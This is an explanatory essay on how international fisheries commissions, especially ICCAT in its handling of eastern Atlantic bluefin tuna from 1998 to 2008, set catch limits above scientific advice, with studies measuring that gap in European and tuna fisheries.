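# Fisheries commissions that set catch limits above scientific advice, and what their record suggests for limits on AI computing power

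## How countries that share a fish stock are supposed to set a catch limit

In November 2008 the members of the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) met in Marrakech and limited the next year's catch of bluefin tuna in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean to 22,000 tonnes, although scientists had recommended 8,500 to 15,000 tonnes, according to EUobserver's *Tuna campaigners blame EU for unsustainable quota* (2008). The United States had urged members to lower the limit from about 29,000 tonnes to 15,000, according to NOAA (2008), the American government's ocean and fisheries agency.

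ICCAT is a regional fisheries commission (officially a regional fisheries management organization, or RFMO), a treaty body in which countries jointly manage fish stocks they share. A stock is a population of one species that managers treat as a unit. Most of the roughly 50 regional fishery bodies can only advise their members, according to *Regional fisheries management organizations and advisory bodies* (Lobach, Petersson and colleagues, 2020), but the commissions can adopt binding measures. GRID-Arendal's *List of RFMOs* separates tuna commissions such as ICCAT from general ones, which can regulate almost any species in their area, and from a few specialised bodies. The tunas that the tuna commissions manage are worth more than $40 billion a year, according to *How the International Community Regulates Fisheries Across the Ocean* (2025) by the Pew Charitable Trusts, an American charity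 that campaigns for stricter fishing rules. Pew's *World's Largest Fisheries Management Body Has Chance to Boost Sustainability* (2026) values ICCAT's main species at more than $5 billion.

The main tool of most commissions is the catch limit, or total allowable catch, which is the total weight of a stock that all parties together may catch in a year. A quota is one country's share of that limit.

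### What a stock can yield

A fish stock left to itself grows until food or space runs short. Until then, births and the growth of young fish add more weight each year than natural deaths remove. Fishers can take that difference, the surplus, without shrinking the stock. The simplest description of it is the logistic model:

yearly surplus = rB(1 − B/K)

Here B is the biomass, the total weight of fish in the water. K is the biomass at which an unfished stock levels off, and r is the yearly growth rate of a very small stock. The surplus is low when B is low, because there are few fish to breed, and low again when B is close to K, because crowding cancels the growth. It peaks at B = K/2, where it equals rK/4. That peak is the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest catch that a stock can replace year after year.

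A hypothetical stock with r = 0.4 and K = 400,000 tonnes has an MSY of 40,000 tonnes a year, which it can sustain only at a biomass of 200,000 tonnes. If past fishing has cut the biomass to 100,000 tonnes, the surplus is 0.4 × 100,000 × (1 − 0.25), or 30,000 tonnes a year. A catch above that shrinks the stock further, and a smaller catch lets it grow.

| Yearly catch | Share of the stock in year one | Stock after one year | Later course |
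|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 t | 15% | 115,000 t | Keeps growing and reaches 200,000 t at the end of year five |
| 30,000 t | 30% | 100,000 t | Stays at half the level that gives MSY |
| 60,000 t | 60% | 70,000 t | Falls to 33,100 t after two years; the fleets take the last fish in year three |

To rebuild the stock, the fleets have to catch less before they can catch more. If they cut their catch from 30,000 tonnes a year to 15,000 for five years, they give up 75,000 tonnes. After that they can take 40,000 tonnes a year, 10,000 more than before the cut, but their total catch does not match what a steady 30,000 would have given them until the thirteenth year.

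A stock is "overfished" when it has too few fish, usually judged against the biomass that gives MSY or some fraction of it. "Overfishing" means catching fish at too high a rate, whatever the size of the stock. In the example, the rate that goes with MSY is 40,000 tonnes out of 200,000, or 20 percent a year. A catch of 15,000 tonnes from a stock of 100,000 is therefore not overfishing, although the stock is below its MSY level and will stay there for years. A catch of 30,000 tonnes from the same stock is overfishing, even though it is 10,000 tonnes less than MSY and the stock does not shrink. A delegate who correctly defends a limit as below MSY may therefore still be proposing overfishing.

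Real assessments are more elaborate. They usually track fish by age, estimating how many of those born each year survive fishing and natural causes of death, because only adults spawn. Scientists cannot count the stock directly, so they infer its size from catches, fishing effort, surveys and samples of fish, and their estimates carry wide uncertainty. Suppose they estimate the invented stock at 100,000 tonnes when it is really 80,000. The true surplus is 25,600 tonnes. A catch of 30,000 tonnes, which would hold a stock of 100,000 tonnes steady, shrinks the real stock faster each year and empties it in the eighth.

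### Why sharing a stock invites overfishing

A single owner of this stock would have good reason to wait. At 100,000 tonnes, each extra tonne left in the water adds about 0.2 tonnes to the next year's surplus, so an owner who forgoes a tonne has about 1.2 tonnes a year later. If ten countries with equal fleets fish the same stock without an agreement, a country that forgoes a tonne gives up the whole tonne but can expect to catch only about a tenth of the resulting 1.2 tonnes, or 0.12 tonnes. Each country therefore does better in the short run by continuing to fish, and together they can run the stock down until all ten catch less than they could have.

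Economists call this a common-pool problem, which arises when it is hard to keep users out and whatever one user takes is gone for the others. An agreed limit can solve it, but only if each country expects the others to keep to their shares, because a country that holds back while its neighbours cheat gets the 0.12 tonnes again.

### The duty to cooperate

A coastal state can act as the owner of the fish in its own waters. Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, it controls fishing in its exclusive economic zone, which can reach 200 nautical miles from shore, and it must determine the allowable catch there. On the high seas, beyond these zones, nationals of every country have a right to fish, subject to their treaty obligations. A vessel there is, with few exceptions, under the sole jurisdiction of its flag state, the country that registered it. If another government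 has clear grounds to think that the flag state has failed to control a ship, it may report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate.

Many valuable stocks cross these lines, and the convention requires the countries that share them to cooperate. Countries whose zones contain the same stock "shall seek" to agree on conservation measures. The same wording applies to a coastal state and the countries that fish the same stock just outside its zone. The convention goes somewhat further for highly migratory species such as tuna, requiring the countries concerned to cooperate and, where no suitable organization exists, to work together to establish one. High-seas catch limits must be based on the best scientific evidence available and aim to keep stocks at, or restore them to, levels that can produce MSY, "as qualified by relevant environmental and economic factors".

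These are mostly duties to negotiate, so a country that bargains in good faith but reaches no agreement has not clearly broken them. The mention of economic factors also gives delegates some legal basis for letting a stock recover more slowly than it biologically could.

Governments tightened the rules through the United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement (1995), which took effect in December 2001. Where a commission has authority over a stock, countries that fish for it on the high seas must join the commission or agree to apply its measures, and only those that do so may fish the stock. In principle, this excludes free riders that would catch the fish members leave when they cut back, but the agreement binds only the countries that have joined it.

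The United Nations agreement also requires the precautionary approach. Governments must be more cautious when information is uncertain or unreliable, and they may not use a lack of adequate science as a reason to postpone action. For each stock, they are to set a target reference point, which is where managers want the fishery to be, and a limit reference point, which is a boundary that the stock should have a very low risk of crossing. Governments should also decide beforehand what they will do if a stock crosses that boundary. Commissions have since developed this idea into management procedures, which are rules agreed in advance for using new data to set the next catch limit.

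The agreement keeps MSY as the level for rebuilding stocks but treats the fishing rate that produces MSY as a minimum standard for the limit, which makes that rate a ceiling. For the invented stock, the ceiling is 20 percent of the fish, or 20,000 tonnes in the first year. A manager who allows for the chance that only 80,000 tonnes of fish are left would cap the catch at 16,000 tonnes.

### From catch reports to quotas

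Any country may apply to join a commission, and the members usually include the region's coastal states, countries whose fleets travel there to fish, and some that import the catch. Commissions work on a yearly cycle. ICCAT's founding treaty, the *International Convention for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas* (reprinted by Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2019), calls for a regular meeting only every two years, but members hold special meetings in between.

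First, the members' own fisheries authorities gather logbooks and landing records from their fleets and report the catches to the commission. Under the United Nations agreement, the data should cover catches by species and fleet, fish thrown back, fishing effort, and the place and time of fishing. The agreement also recommends checks such as satellite position reports, observers on board and sampling in port. Under ICCAT's 1966 convention, members agree only to supply "any available" statistics and biological information on request.

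Scientists then assess the stock. At ICCAT, the Standing Committee on Research and Statistics (SCRS) does this, using scientists sent by member countries. Some commissions get their advice from an outside body instead. The North East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, for example, gets it from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), according to *Regional bodies involved in the management of deep-sea fisheries*, a page from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). A full assessment is a large job, and scientists do not repeat it for every stock every year. The advice also always rests on somewhat old data, because scientists receive one year's catch data the next year and use it to advise on a limit for the year after that.

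The scientific body bases its advice on the assessment. The advice may be a single tonnage, a range like the one for bluefin in 2008, or a table that gives, for each possible catch, the chance that the stock will recover by a certain year. A range or a table lets the delegates choose how much risk to accept, which also allows them to set a high limit. The choice should be theirs, because biologists cannot determine how much a government should value next year's income against the catch a decade later. The Pew Charitable Trusts argue that where members have not agreed on long-term objectives, this room for interpretation leads to slow, political negotiations that often end in limits far above what is sustainable.

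Government delegates agree the catch limit, and the scientific advice does not bind them. Under its convention, ICCAT "may, on the basis of scientific evidence", adopt measures to keep stocks at levels that permit the maximum sustainable catch, but this wording does not require it to follow the scientists' recommended limit.

The members also have to divide the limit into quotas. The United Nations agreement leaves them to settle how to do this and how to accommodate newcomers, and it gives no formula for either.

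After the meeting, each country enforces the limit on its own fleet. Its government typically licenses vessels, divides the quota among them, closes the season when the quota runs out and punishes vessels that keep fishing. ICCAT's members agree to do whatever is necessary to enforce the convention and to report periodically on what they have done. Most commissions have a compliance committee that reviews each member's record, but penalties with financial consequences are rare, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts. The governments that set the limit therefore also enforce it and report the catches, and each of them has a fishing industry at home.

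### Consensus, votes and objections

Most commissions usually decide by consensus, meaning a measure passes if no member at the meeting opposes it. This gives every member a veto, so the outcome tends to move toward what the most reluctant member will accept. Voting allows a majority to overrule the holdouts. Under ICCAT's convention, each member has one vote, a simple majority is ordinarily enough, and two-thirds of the members make a quorum. However, a measure needs the approval of two-thirds of all members when the full commission acts on its own initiative on a species that already has a specialist panel of members.

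A drafting group at ICCAT (2015) proposed that the commission generally decide by consensus and fall back on a two-thirds vote. Members adopted a protocol amending the convention in 2019, but three-fourths of them must accept it before it takes effect. By mid-2026 ICCAT listed seven acceptances and three new members that count as having accepted. The commission already had 45 countries and the European Commission as members in 2008, by NOAA's count, so the old voting rules are likely to stand for some time.

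A member that loses a vote may still have a way out. Many fisheries treaties contain an objection procedure, a rule that lets a member exempt itself from a decision it dislikes. At ICCAT a catch limit takes the form of a "recommendation", which despite the name becomes binding six months after the commission notifies its members. If a member objects within the six months, the measure waits another 60 days for everyone, and other members can use that time to object as well. The result depends on how many do:

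- If fewer than a quarter of the members object, the commission notifies them that their objections have no effect. Each then has 60 days to reaffirm, and a member that does so is exempt.
- If more than a quarter but less than a majority object, the limit applies to the remaining members only.
- If a majority object, the limit does not take effect for anyone.

A member can withdraw its objection at any time. In a resolution by ICCAT (2012), members asked one another to lodge objections at least 45 days before the extended period ends, to avoid delaying a measure further. When nobody objects, the procedure only delays the measure. For example, ICCAT said its 2025 recommendations would take effect on 18 June 2026 if no member objected.

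The right to object weakens the vote. A majority can outvote the government of a large fishing fleet, but if that government objects, the limit does not bind its fleet, and its vessels can catch the fish that the others leave in the water. Delegates therefore have a reason to seek a limit that everyone will accept, even when they have the votes for a lower one.

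## Atlantic bluefin tuna quotas and scientific advice, 1998 to 2008

ICCAT manages Atlantic bluefin tuna as two stocks, divided at 45° west. The western stock spawns in the Gulf of Mexico. The eastern stock is far larger and spawns in the Mediterranean, and the countries around that sea take most of the catch. The European Community, the branch of the European Union that then handled fisheries, was a single member of ICCAT and held 63 percent of the eastern catch limit in 1999.

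From 1999 to 2008, ICCAT kept the eastern catch limit between 28,500 and 32,000 tonnes, except in 2002, when it set none. The scientists' figures changed far more, which explains most of the growing gap in the table.

| Year of decision | Fishing year | SCRS advice | Limit adopted | Limit ÷ advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1999 | 33,000 t or more not sustainable | 32,000 t | 0.97 |
| 1998 | 2000 | 33,000 t or more not sustainable | 29,500 t | 0.89 |
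| 2000 | 2001 | 1998 advice repeated, no new assessment | 29,500 t | 0.89 |
| none | 2002 | No new assessment | None | none |
| 2002 | 2003 to 2006 | No short-term advice (26,000 t by the American account) | 32,000 t a year | none (1.23) |
| 2006 | 2007 | About 15,000 t | 29,500 t | 1.97 |
| 2006 | 2008 | About 15,000 t | 28,500 t | 1.90 |
| 2008 | 2009 | 8,500 to 15,000 t | 22,000 t | 1.47 to 2.59 |
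| 2008 | 2010 (later cut again) | 8,500 to 15,000 t | 19,950 t | 1.33 to 2.35 |

For 1999 to 2001, the advice column gives a catch that the SCRS ruled out, while from 2007 it gives one that the SCRS thought the stock could sustain. A ratio just below one in the first rows therefore does not show that ICCAT followed its scientists' advice.

### The first limits

A recommendation by ICCAT (1994) called on each member to hold its 1995 catch to the level of 1993 or 1994, whichever was higher, and then cut it by 25 percent by the end of 1998, or by less if the SCRS specified a smaller cut. Members were also to work out a long-term recovery plan by 1998. The recommendation set no total in tonnes. Each country measured its cut against its own reported catch, so it stood to gain from reporting a large one for the base years. In 1995 members noted some unusually high reports for 1994 and adopted a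 further measure against increases, according to *Summary of Measures Taken Historically by ICCAT for Bluefin Tuna*, a document circulated under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. The *Summary* describes the early limits as "largely ineffective" in stopping landings from growing. ICCAT did not adopt the recovery plan until 2006, eight years after it was due.

In 1998 ICCAT set its first total catch limits for the eastern stock, at 32,000 tonnes for 1999 and 29,500 tonnes for 2000 (ICCAT 1998). Its scientific committee, the SCRS, had advised that a yearly catch of 33,000 tonnes or more would not be sustainable. The 1999 limit was 1,000 tonnes lower, but the committee had not said that a catch of that size would be safe. In the preamble to the measure, members wrote of reconciling conservation with the needs of coastal communities that depended on the fishery.

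Morocco and Libya objected to the catch limit. ICCAT had based most quotas on catches in 1993 or 1994, which gave Morocco 820 tonnes and Libya 1,300. Their objections exempted them from the limit and delayed it for everyone else. Another bluefin rule from the same meeting took effect on 21 June 1999, but the catch limit did not take effect until 20 August, 60 days later. By then the fleets had fished through June, when they take most of the Mediterranean catch.

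ICCAT (2000) kept the limit for 2001 at 29,500 tonnes but let Morocco and Libya set their own limits, which were 3,028 and 1,570 tonnes. The other countries' shares came to 27,545 tonnes. Together, the countries planned to take up to 32,143 tonnes, 2,643 tonnes more than the limit in the same document. They set no limit for 2002.

### Advice without an assessment

By then the SCRS could only repeat its old advice. Its scientists had assessed bluefin every two years since 1970, but in 2000 they postponed the quantitative assessment for the first time (Fromentin 2003, *The East Atlantic and Mediterranean bluefin tuna stock management*). Fromentin, a French fisheries scientist who co-chaired the 2008 assessment of the eastern stock, attributes much of the postponement to problems with the catch figures. Under-reporting was widespread, and in 1998 several governments asked to revise their official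 catches for 1991 to 1997 because a country's quota would depend on its past catch. The revision raised the total by 20 to 25 percent. ICCAT used the older figures when it divided up the first limit, but the scientists still had to decide which set to believe.

Fishing effort was no easier to measure. Scientists often judge the trend in a stock from the catch per vessel or per day, which should fall as fish become scarce. But most of the bluefin catch came from purse seiners, which close a large net around a whole school. Between 1970 and 1998 the standard purse seiner doubled in length and became four times as powerful, and the fleet increasingly used sonar, bird radar and spotter planes. A fleet whose boats and equipment improve this fast can keep up its catch per day while the stock shrinks.

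Fromentin also lists gaps in biological knowledge. Nobody had measured how many Atlantic bluefin die of natural causes, and scientists estimated the age of large fish from their size, although older age groups overlap in size. In simulations, putting about 20 percent of the fish in the wrong age group led to a severe underestimate of fishing mortality, the rate at which fishing kills fish. Such errors could make the stock look safer than it was.

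The SCRS completed an assessment in 2002 but judged the data too poor to support any short-term advice. It added that the stock could sustain current or higher catches if members considerably reduced fishing mortality, either overall or on young fish. ICCAT (2002) cited both statements in a plan that fixed the limit at 32,000 tonnes a year from 2003 to 2006. This was 2,500 tonnes higher than the previous limit, although the precautionary approach requires lower limits when data are worse.

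The commission seems to have set a higher total to make room for countries that wanted larger quotas without taking much from those that already had them. Morocco received 3,030 tonnes for 2003, almost exactly what it had claimed for itself in 2001, and Algeria received 1,500. The European Community and Japan, the two largest quota holders in 2001, gave up only 8 tonnes between them.

The United States reluctantly accepted the plan because the countries fishing the eastern stock promised better data and smaller catches of young fish. Four years later, its delegation said the limit had been "much higher than the scientific advice", which American officials put at 26,000 tonnes. The disagreement over whether there was any advice to exceed probably arises because some people count the SCRS's earlier work and others count only its 2002 report.

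### Dubrovnik, November 2006

The SCRS assessed the stock again in June 2006, in the last year of the plan. Countries had reported landings close to the limit, but the committee estimated the true catch at about 50,000 tonnes. Its chairman told the delegates in Dubrovnik that fleets were fishing at more than three times the rate consistent with MSY, according to ICCAT's *Report for biennial period, 2006-07* (2007). The data were still poor, but this time the scientists ran several kinds of analysis, and every one indicated a high risk that the stock and the fishery would collapse.

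Norway's delegate reminded the meeting that the advised catch of about 15,000 tonnes assumed a closed season during spawning, a higher minimum size and full compliance with the limit. The delegate added that, given ICCAT's past management, perhaps there should be no eastern catch at all.

The European Community proposed a 15-year recovery plan that would lower the catch limit from 29,500 tonnes in 2007 to 25,500 by 2010. Its delegate argued that the SCRS had put more weight on fishing effort and minimum sizes than on the catch limit, and that the plan would halve the catch of young fish in its first year. The delegate expected actual catches of 25,000 to 26,000 tonnes, offered a joint scheme for inspections at sea, and called the approach more realistic because it took account of the needs of the various fisheries. The delegate said of the revised version that there was neither time nor inclination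 to review the scientific basis.

The point about emphasis had some merit, because the SCRS had asked for a combination of measures. But its chairman told the meeting that a higher minimum size would not be enough alone, and that the proposal fell in the red range of the committee's options, which carried a substantial risk of collapse. The plan also did not meet the first condition behind the 15,000 tonnes. Eastern bluefin spawn from mid-May to mid-July, but the plan let purse seiners fish until the end of June. Those boats took 70 to 80 percent of the Mediterranean catch, according to NOAA's *United States Makes Push for Bluefin Tuna Recovery* (2006). Medisamak, a group representing Mediterranean fishing professionals, had asked for a closure starting on 15 July.

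The United States proposed a limit of about 15,000 tonnes, a spawning closure and a numbered tag on the tail of every fish. It objected that the Community's plan forgave past overcatches and would not end overfishing. Norway and Iceland also wanted no more than 15,000 tonnes, and Canada said the plan was not enough to stop the decline. Libya worried that not every country could carry out the new controls.

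The American delegation had motives besides the science. Bluefin from the two stocks mix in the Atlantic, and the delegation blamed mismanagement in the east for the slow recovery of the western stock, which American boats fished. At the same meeting, members cut the western limit from 2,700 to 2,100 tonnes, in line with the advice. The SCRS chairman confirmed that this was equivalent to 15,000 tonnes in the east, so the United States was asking the eastern countries for the same restraint it had just accepted.

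Negotiators failed to reach consensus, so the panel responsible for bluefin took a roll-call vote, the first in ICCAT's history by the American account. Ten members voted for the plan: Algeria, China, Croatia, the European Community, Japan, Korea, Libya, Morocco, Tunisia and Turkey. Nine of them had held shares under the 2002 plan, and the tenth, Turkey, both fished and farmed bluefin. Canada, Norway, the United States and France voted against. France belonged to the European Community but cast this vote through its separate seat for Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, its islands off Newfoundland. Belize, Iceland, Mexico, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines abstained. NOAA reported the result as 10 to 8, which counts the abstentions as votes against.

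The plan's defenders called it "a realistic chance for the gradual recovery of bluefin tuna", as quoted in Agence Europe's *Hard-won international agreement on limiting bluefin tuna catches* (2006). *ICCAT Bluefin Tuna Meeting 2006* (2007), in the American fishing newspaper Fishermen's Voice, accused the eastern countries of buying time and trying to head off an international trade ban. That is a rival's interpretation of their motives, but the members who voted for the plan did know that scientists had warned of a possible collapse. The preamble to the recommendation that set the limits (ICCAT, 2006) repeats the warning.

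Those limits were 29,500 tonnes for 2007, 28,500 for 2008, 27,500 for 2009 and 25,500 for 2010. A 2008 independent review of ICCAT mistakenly gives the 2008 limit as 29,500 tonnes.

The SCRS examined the plan in 2007 and called it a step in the right direction that would probably miss its goal, according to ICCAT's *Report of the 2008 Atlantic Bluefin Tuna Stock Assessment Session* (2008). The plan aimed for a better than even chance of reaching the biomass that gives maximum sustainable yield by the end of 2022. The scientists put the chance at about 50 percent if every country carried out the plan perfectly and as many young fish joined the stock each year as in the 1990s, but they did not expect perfect implementation. In the plan's first year, the European Community declared a provisional catch of about 21,220 tonnes, which exceeded its quota, so ICCAT (2007) ordered deductions from its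 quotas in later years.

### Marrakech, November 2008

For the next assessment, in the summer of 2008, members had supplied data on only 15 percent of landings by the deadline. The scientists filled the gap with trade records and estimates of how much the fleets could catch. The methods produced consistent results, but nobody could tell how accurate they were. According to ICCAT's *Report for biennial period, 2008-09* (2009), the committee ran 72 projections, and only a small share of them showed some possibility of meeting ICCAT's objectives.

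The two ends of the scientists' advised range, 8,500 to 15,000 tonnes, correspond to two fishing rates, not a margin of error. The higher rate, called Fmax, produces the greatest average catch by weight from each young tuna that joins the stock, and it allowed about 15,000 tonnes in the short term. The lower rate, F0.1, is the point where a little more fishing adds only a tenth as much to that catch as it would in a barely fished stock, and it allowed 8,500 tonnes. A delegate who asked for 15,000 tonnes was therefore choosing the least cautious figure the scientists offered, and even that figure depended on closing the spawning grounds in season and on perfect enforcement.

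The European Community first offered to make the cut planned for 2010 a year early, lowering the 2009 quota to 25,500 tonnes, along with stricter controls, limits on fleet size and a longer closure for purse seiners. It argued that the 2006 plan needed more time to show results. Japan, which had voted with the Community in Dubrovnik, now joined several other members in proposing 15,000 tonnes for 2009 and 2010. Its delegate warned that if the stock had not improved by 2010, governments might deal with bluefin under the endangered species treaty and close the Japanese market. The United States also favoured 15,000 tonnes and proposed closing the purse seine fishery for three months. Morocco and the Arab countries concentrated on controls.

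A drafting group merged the proposals, and the Community presented the result, which set quotas of 22,000 tonnes for 2009 and 19,950 for 2010. The text that ICCAT (2008) adopted set 18,500 tonnes for 2011. *Tuna Hardball* (Fishermen's Voice, 2009), written by a participant from the American fishing industry, reports that the final 31 pages appeared at 7:41 on Monday evening, the last scheduled day of the meeting.

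Libya, the United States, Canada, Brazil, Mexico, Norway, Belize and South Africa regretted that the plan ignored the scientific advice, but they let it pass by consensus. The American newspaper quotes Libya's delegate as saying "We do not respect scientists" and declaring ICCAT dead. Its writer took this as contempt, but in light of the official minutes it looks more like a complaint about the commission.

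Other accounts suggest that the bargaining was rougher than the minutes show. *Is this the end of the bluefin tuna?* (McCarthy, 2008) reported allegations that the European Union had threatened developing countries with trade sanctions if they backed lower limits and longer closures, and that some countries' names appeared on the stricter proposals and then disappeared. The article gives no source for the alleged threats.

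Supporters could point to a real cut of 23 percent in the limit from 2008 to 2009. According to a briefing in EUbusiness (2008), there would be an "immediate and significant reduction in fishing pressure". Purse seiners would have to stop fishing on 15 June, two weeks earlier than before, with up to five extra days for boats that had lost time to bad weather. They could still fish for about the first half of the spawning season. Libya, Morocco and Tunisia could add 674 tonnes of uncaught quota from 2005 and 2006 to their catches in 2009, and the same amount again in 2010. The European Community had to give up 4,020 tonnes of quota for its overcatch in 2007, but members let it leave three-quarters of that until 2011 and 2012.

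## How often catch limits exceed scientific advice, and by how much

ICCAT's limits for eastern bluefin in 2007 and 2008 were almost twice what its scientists advised. Limits in other fisheries also commonly exceed the advice, but usually by a smaller margin. The apparent margin depends a good deal on how researchers measure it.

### Three measures of the gap

One measure is the share of decisions in which the limit exceeds the advice, but it counts an excess of 1 percent the same as an excess of 100 percent. Another is the size of the excess as a percentage of the advice, so a limit of 12,000 tonnes exceeds advice of 10,000 tonnes by 20 percent. To combine stocks, researchers can average these percentages, which gives a tiny stock as much weight as a huge one, or add up the tonnes first, which lets a few huge stocks dominate the result. Neither measure covers what fleets actually catch,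 so researchers also need to compare the catch with the limit.

The three measures can disagree badly, as in this invented set of four decisions:

| Stock | Advice | Limit | Catch | Limit compared with advice | Catch compared with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 t | 100,000 t | 125,000 t | equal | +25% |
| B | 10,000 t | 11,000 t | 9,000 t | +10% | −18% |
| C | 1,000 t | 2,000 t | 1,500 t | +100% | −25% |
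| D | 0 t | 500 t | 500 t | no percentage | equal |
| All four | 111,000 t | 113,500 t | 136,000 t | +2% | +20% |

Three of the four limits exceed the advice. The average excess for stocks A, B and C is 37 percent. Stock D has no percentage because the scientists advised no fishing, so the calculation would require dividing by zero. Scoring it as 100 percent raises the average to about 53 percent. By weight, the limits exceed the advice by only 2 percent. The fleets then catch 20 percent more than the limits allow, and all of the overcatch comes from stock A, the only one for which the delegates followed the advice.

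Limits for eastern bluefin tuna were above the scientific advice, and catches were well above the limits. Most studies that cover many stocks compare limits with advice, but not catches with limits.

### Tuna commissions

In *On the importance of clarity in scientific advice for fisheries management*, Galland, Nickson and colleagues (2018) compared all the advice ICCAT had received from its scientists since 1970 with the measures it adopted, counting only exact matches as following the advice. ICCAT followed the advice 39.0 percent of the time, adopted something different 20.6 percent of the time and took no action 40.4 percent of the time. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), whose scientists began advising it in 2005, followed the advice 17.0 percent of the time and took no action 59.6 percent of the time, excluding north Pacific stocks.

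These figures cover management measures in general, so they don't show what share of catch limits were too high. They also depend heavily on how inaction is counted. Among the measures that were adopted, about 65 percent of ICCAT's and about 42 percent of the WCPFC's matched the advice. Galland and colleagues reasonably count inaction as failure, because the scientists had recommended a step that the members did not take. But their score does not separate members who rejected the advice from members who needed another year to agree, and it counts a partial cut the same as no cut.

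### European waters

Most of the other evidence comes from the Northeast Atlantic, where ICES publishes advice on dozens of stocks. European Union (EU) fisheries ministers meet every December to agree on catch limits for waters their countries share. They act under EU law, not as a regional commission, but they bargain in a similar way, and the EU negotiates many limits with non-EU countries such as Norway.

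*Fisheries mismanagement* (O'Leary, Smart and colleagues, 2011) compares the catch limits European ministers set from 1987 to 2011 with the scientific advice. The limits were above the advice in 68 percent of decisions, matched it in 18 percent and were below it in 14 percent. The average excess was 33 percent. The article's abstract refers to 11 stocks, but O'Leary's doctoral thesis, *Reconciling Science and Politics in Marine Resource Management* (2012), describes the data as 877 decisions on 44 stocks of 11 species. Whenever scientists advised no fishing, ministers still allowed some. O'Leary scored each of those decisions as an excess of 100 percent, but leaving them out made no significant difference.

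Ministers departed from the scientific advice more often for cod than for whiting, in 84 percent of decisions compared with 56 percent. But the average excess was slightly larger for whiting, at 45 percent compared with 41 percent for cod.

O'Leary and colleagues also modelled what such an excess does to a stock. After Cook and colleagues criticised the model as unrealistic, O'Leary's team reran it using the natural variation recorded in numbers of young cod and herring. A stock counted as collapsed when it fell below a tenth of its unfished size. If managers kept catches to the maximum sustainable yield, the chance of collapse within 40 years was 1 percent for herring and zero for cod. With limits a third higher, it was 10 percent for herring and 5 percent for cod. The chances rose much further when the model included young fish that die in nets without appearing in the catch figures.

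In *Political overfishing*, Voss, Hoffmann and colleagues studied 73 stocks from 1987 to 2013 and found that ministers set the limit within 10 percent of the scientific advice in 41 percent of cases. Many of the decisions that O'Leary counted as above the advice therefore probably exceeded it only slightly. Some limits were far below the advice. For one Baltic plaice stock, the advised catch was typically more than four times the limit.

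Limits exceeded the advice most in the Bay of Biscay and off the Iberian coast. The article's text puts the excess there at 164 percent, but its table gives an average ratio of advice to limit of 0.61, which implies limits about 1.64 times the advice. The researchers probably meant 64 percent.

*Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) covers about 3,000 EU catch limits from 2001 to 2015, roughly half of which could be compared with ICES advice. Its results are weighted by tonnage. On average, the limits exceeded the advice by 20 percent, or about 471,000 tonnes a year. Limits below the advice counted as zero excess, so caution over one stock could not cancel out excess on another. Six species, led by blue whiting, accounted for about 80 percent of the excess tonnage. Limits were 24 percent above the advice where countries outside the EU held more than a third of the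 total, and 19 percent above it elsewhere.

The European studies confirm one another less strongly than independent studies would, because all of them use ICES records for overlapping years and O'Leary also co-wrote the study by Carpenter and colleagues.

### Ranges and vague wording

Scientists often recommend a range, so the size of any excess depends on which point in the range it is measured from. In 1998 ICCAT's scientists recommended a limit of 1,500 to 2,500 tonnes for western bluefin, and members chose 2,500. That limit equaled the top of the range, but it was 25 percent above the midpoint, which Carpenter and colleagues use, and 67 percent above the bottom. Galland and colleagues appear to count any limit within a range as following the advice, so their method is lenient on this point.

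Galland and colleagues argue that unclear advice raises catch limits, because when the advice gives a range, delegates treat the top of it as scientifically sound. Loose wording can have the same effect. In 2014 ICCAT's scientific committee wrote that the catch of eastern bluefin could rise gradually, "in steps over e.g. 2 or 3 years", to the committee's most cautious estimate of maximum sustainable yield. ICCAT's members took this to mean that the catch could reach that level within two or three years, and they adopted yearly increases. A co-chair of the assessment told Galland and colleagues that each step was supposed to last two or three years, so that scientists could see its effect before the next one.

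In 2015 scientists projected the recovery of Atlantic bigeye tuna through 2028, an arbitrary end date for the model. Delegates treated that year as a recommended deadline and adopted a plan with only a 49 percent chance of meeting it. Galland and colleagues think the species could have recovered sooner because it matures early and produces many eggs.

They say that vague advice almost always leads to higher catches or slower recovery. Their evidence is a handful of cases they chose, some from meetings they attended, rather than a systematic count. Vague advice could plausibly have this effect, though, because a delegate under pressure from a fishing industry has good reason to prefer the more generous reading. One of their examples also suggests that plain wording can offset a wide range of options. In 2008 the scientists gave options for western bluefin from zero to 2,400 tonnes but strongly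 advised against any increase. ICCAT held the limit steady and lowered it for the following year.

Mediterranean swordfish is weaker support for Galland and colleagues' argument. ICCAT's scientists gave no advice on the stock in five of the years from 1996 to 2006, partly because members had ignored earlier advice so often. When the scientists did advise a limit in 2016, members set one more than 50 percent higher. The spawning stock was then at 12 percent of the level that gives maximum sustainable yield. Galland and colleagues found the tables in the 2016 advice hard to follow, but clearer tables might not have changed much.

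Galland and colleagues want scientists to recommend a single catch figure where they can, and otherwise to state the chance of success at each level of catch. A single figure is harder to misread, but it leaves scientists to decide how much risk to accept unless governments have already done so.

### Advice that is itself too high

A catch limit can match scientific advice and still be too high if scientists have overestimated the stock, as they did with northern cod off Newfoundland before it collapsed.

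Froese, a fisheries scientist in Kiel, Germany, and colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that such errors are systematic in northern Europe. They concentrated on the western Baltic, where only EU countries fish. ICES repeatedly predicted that stocks there would recover when they were stagnating or shrinking, according to GEOMAR's *Why Europe’s Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink* (2025), a summary by Froese's research centre. The European Commission, the EU's executive, often proposed limits above the already high advice, and ministers usually approved them or raised them further. In some years the limits exceeded the amount of fish in the water. Boats caught less than the limits allowed because the last fish were not worth the cost of finding, so the low catches were a sign that the limits had no effect rather than a sign of restraint.

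In *Has European fisheries management systematically failed?*, Zimmermann, Kraus and Kempf (2025) reject this account. They report that, for 63 stocks, ICES's predictions of spawning biomass differed by an average of 3 percent from what scientists observed the following year. They attribute the Baltic errors to warming, oxygen loss and other changes that came too fast for models based on past data. They add that ICES has corrected for systematic errors since 2020, and that from 2020 to 2023 ministers set limits for western Baltic cod below the advice.

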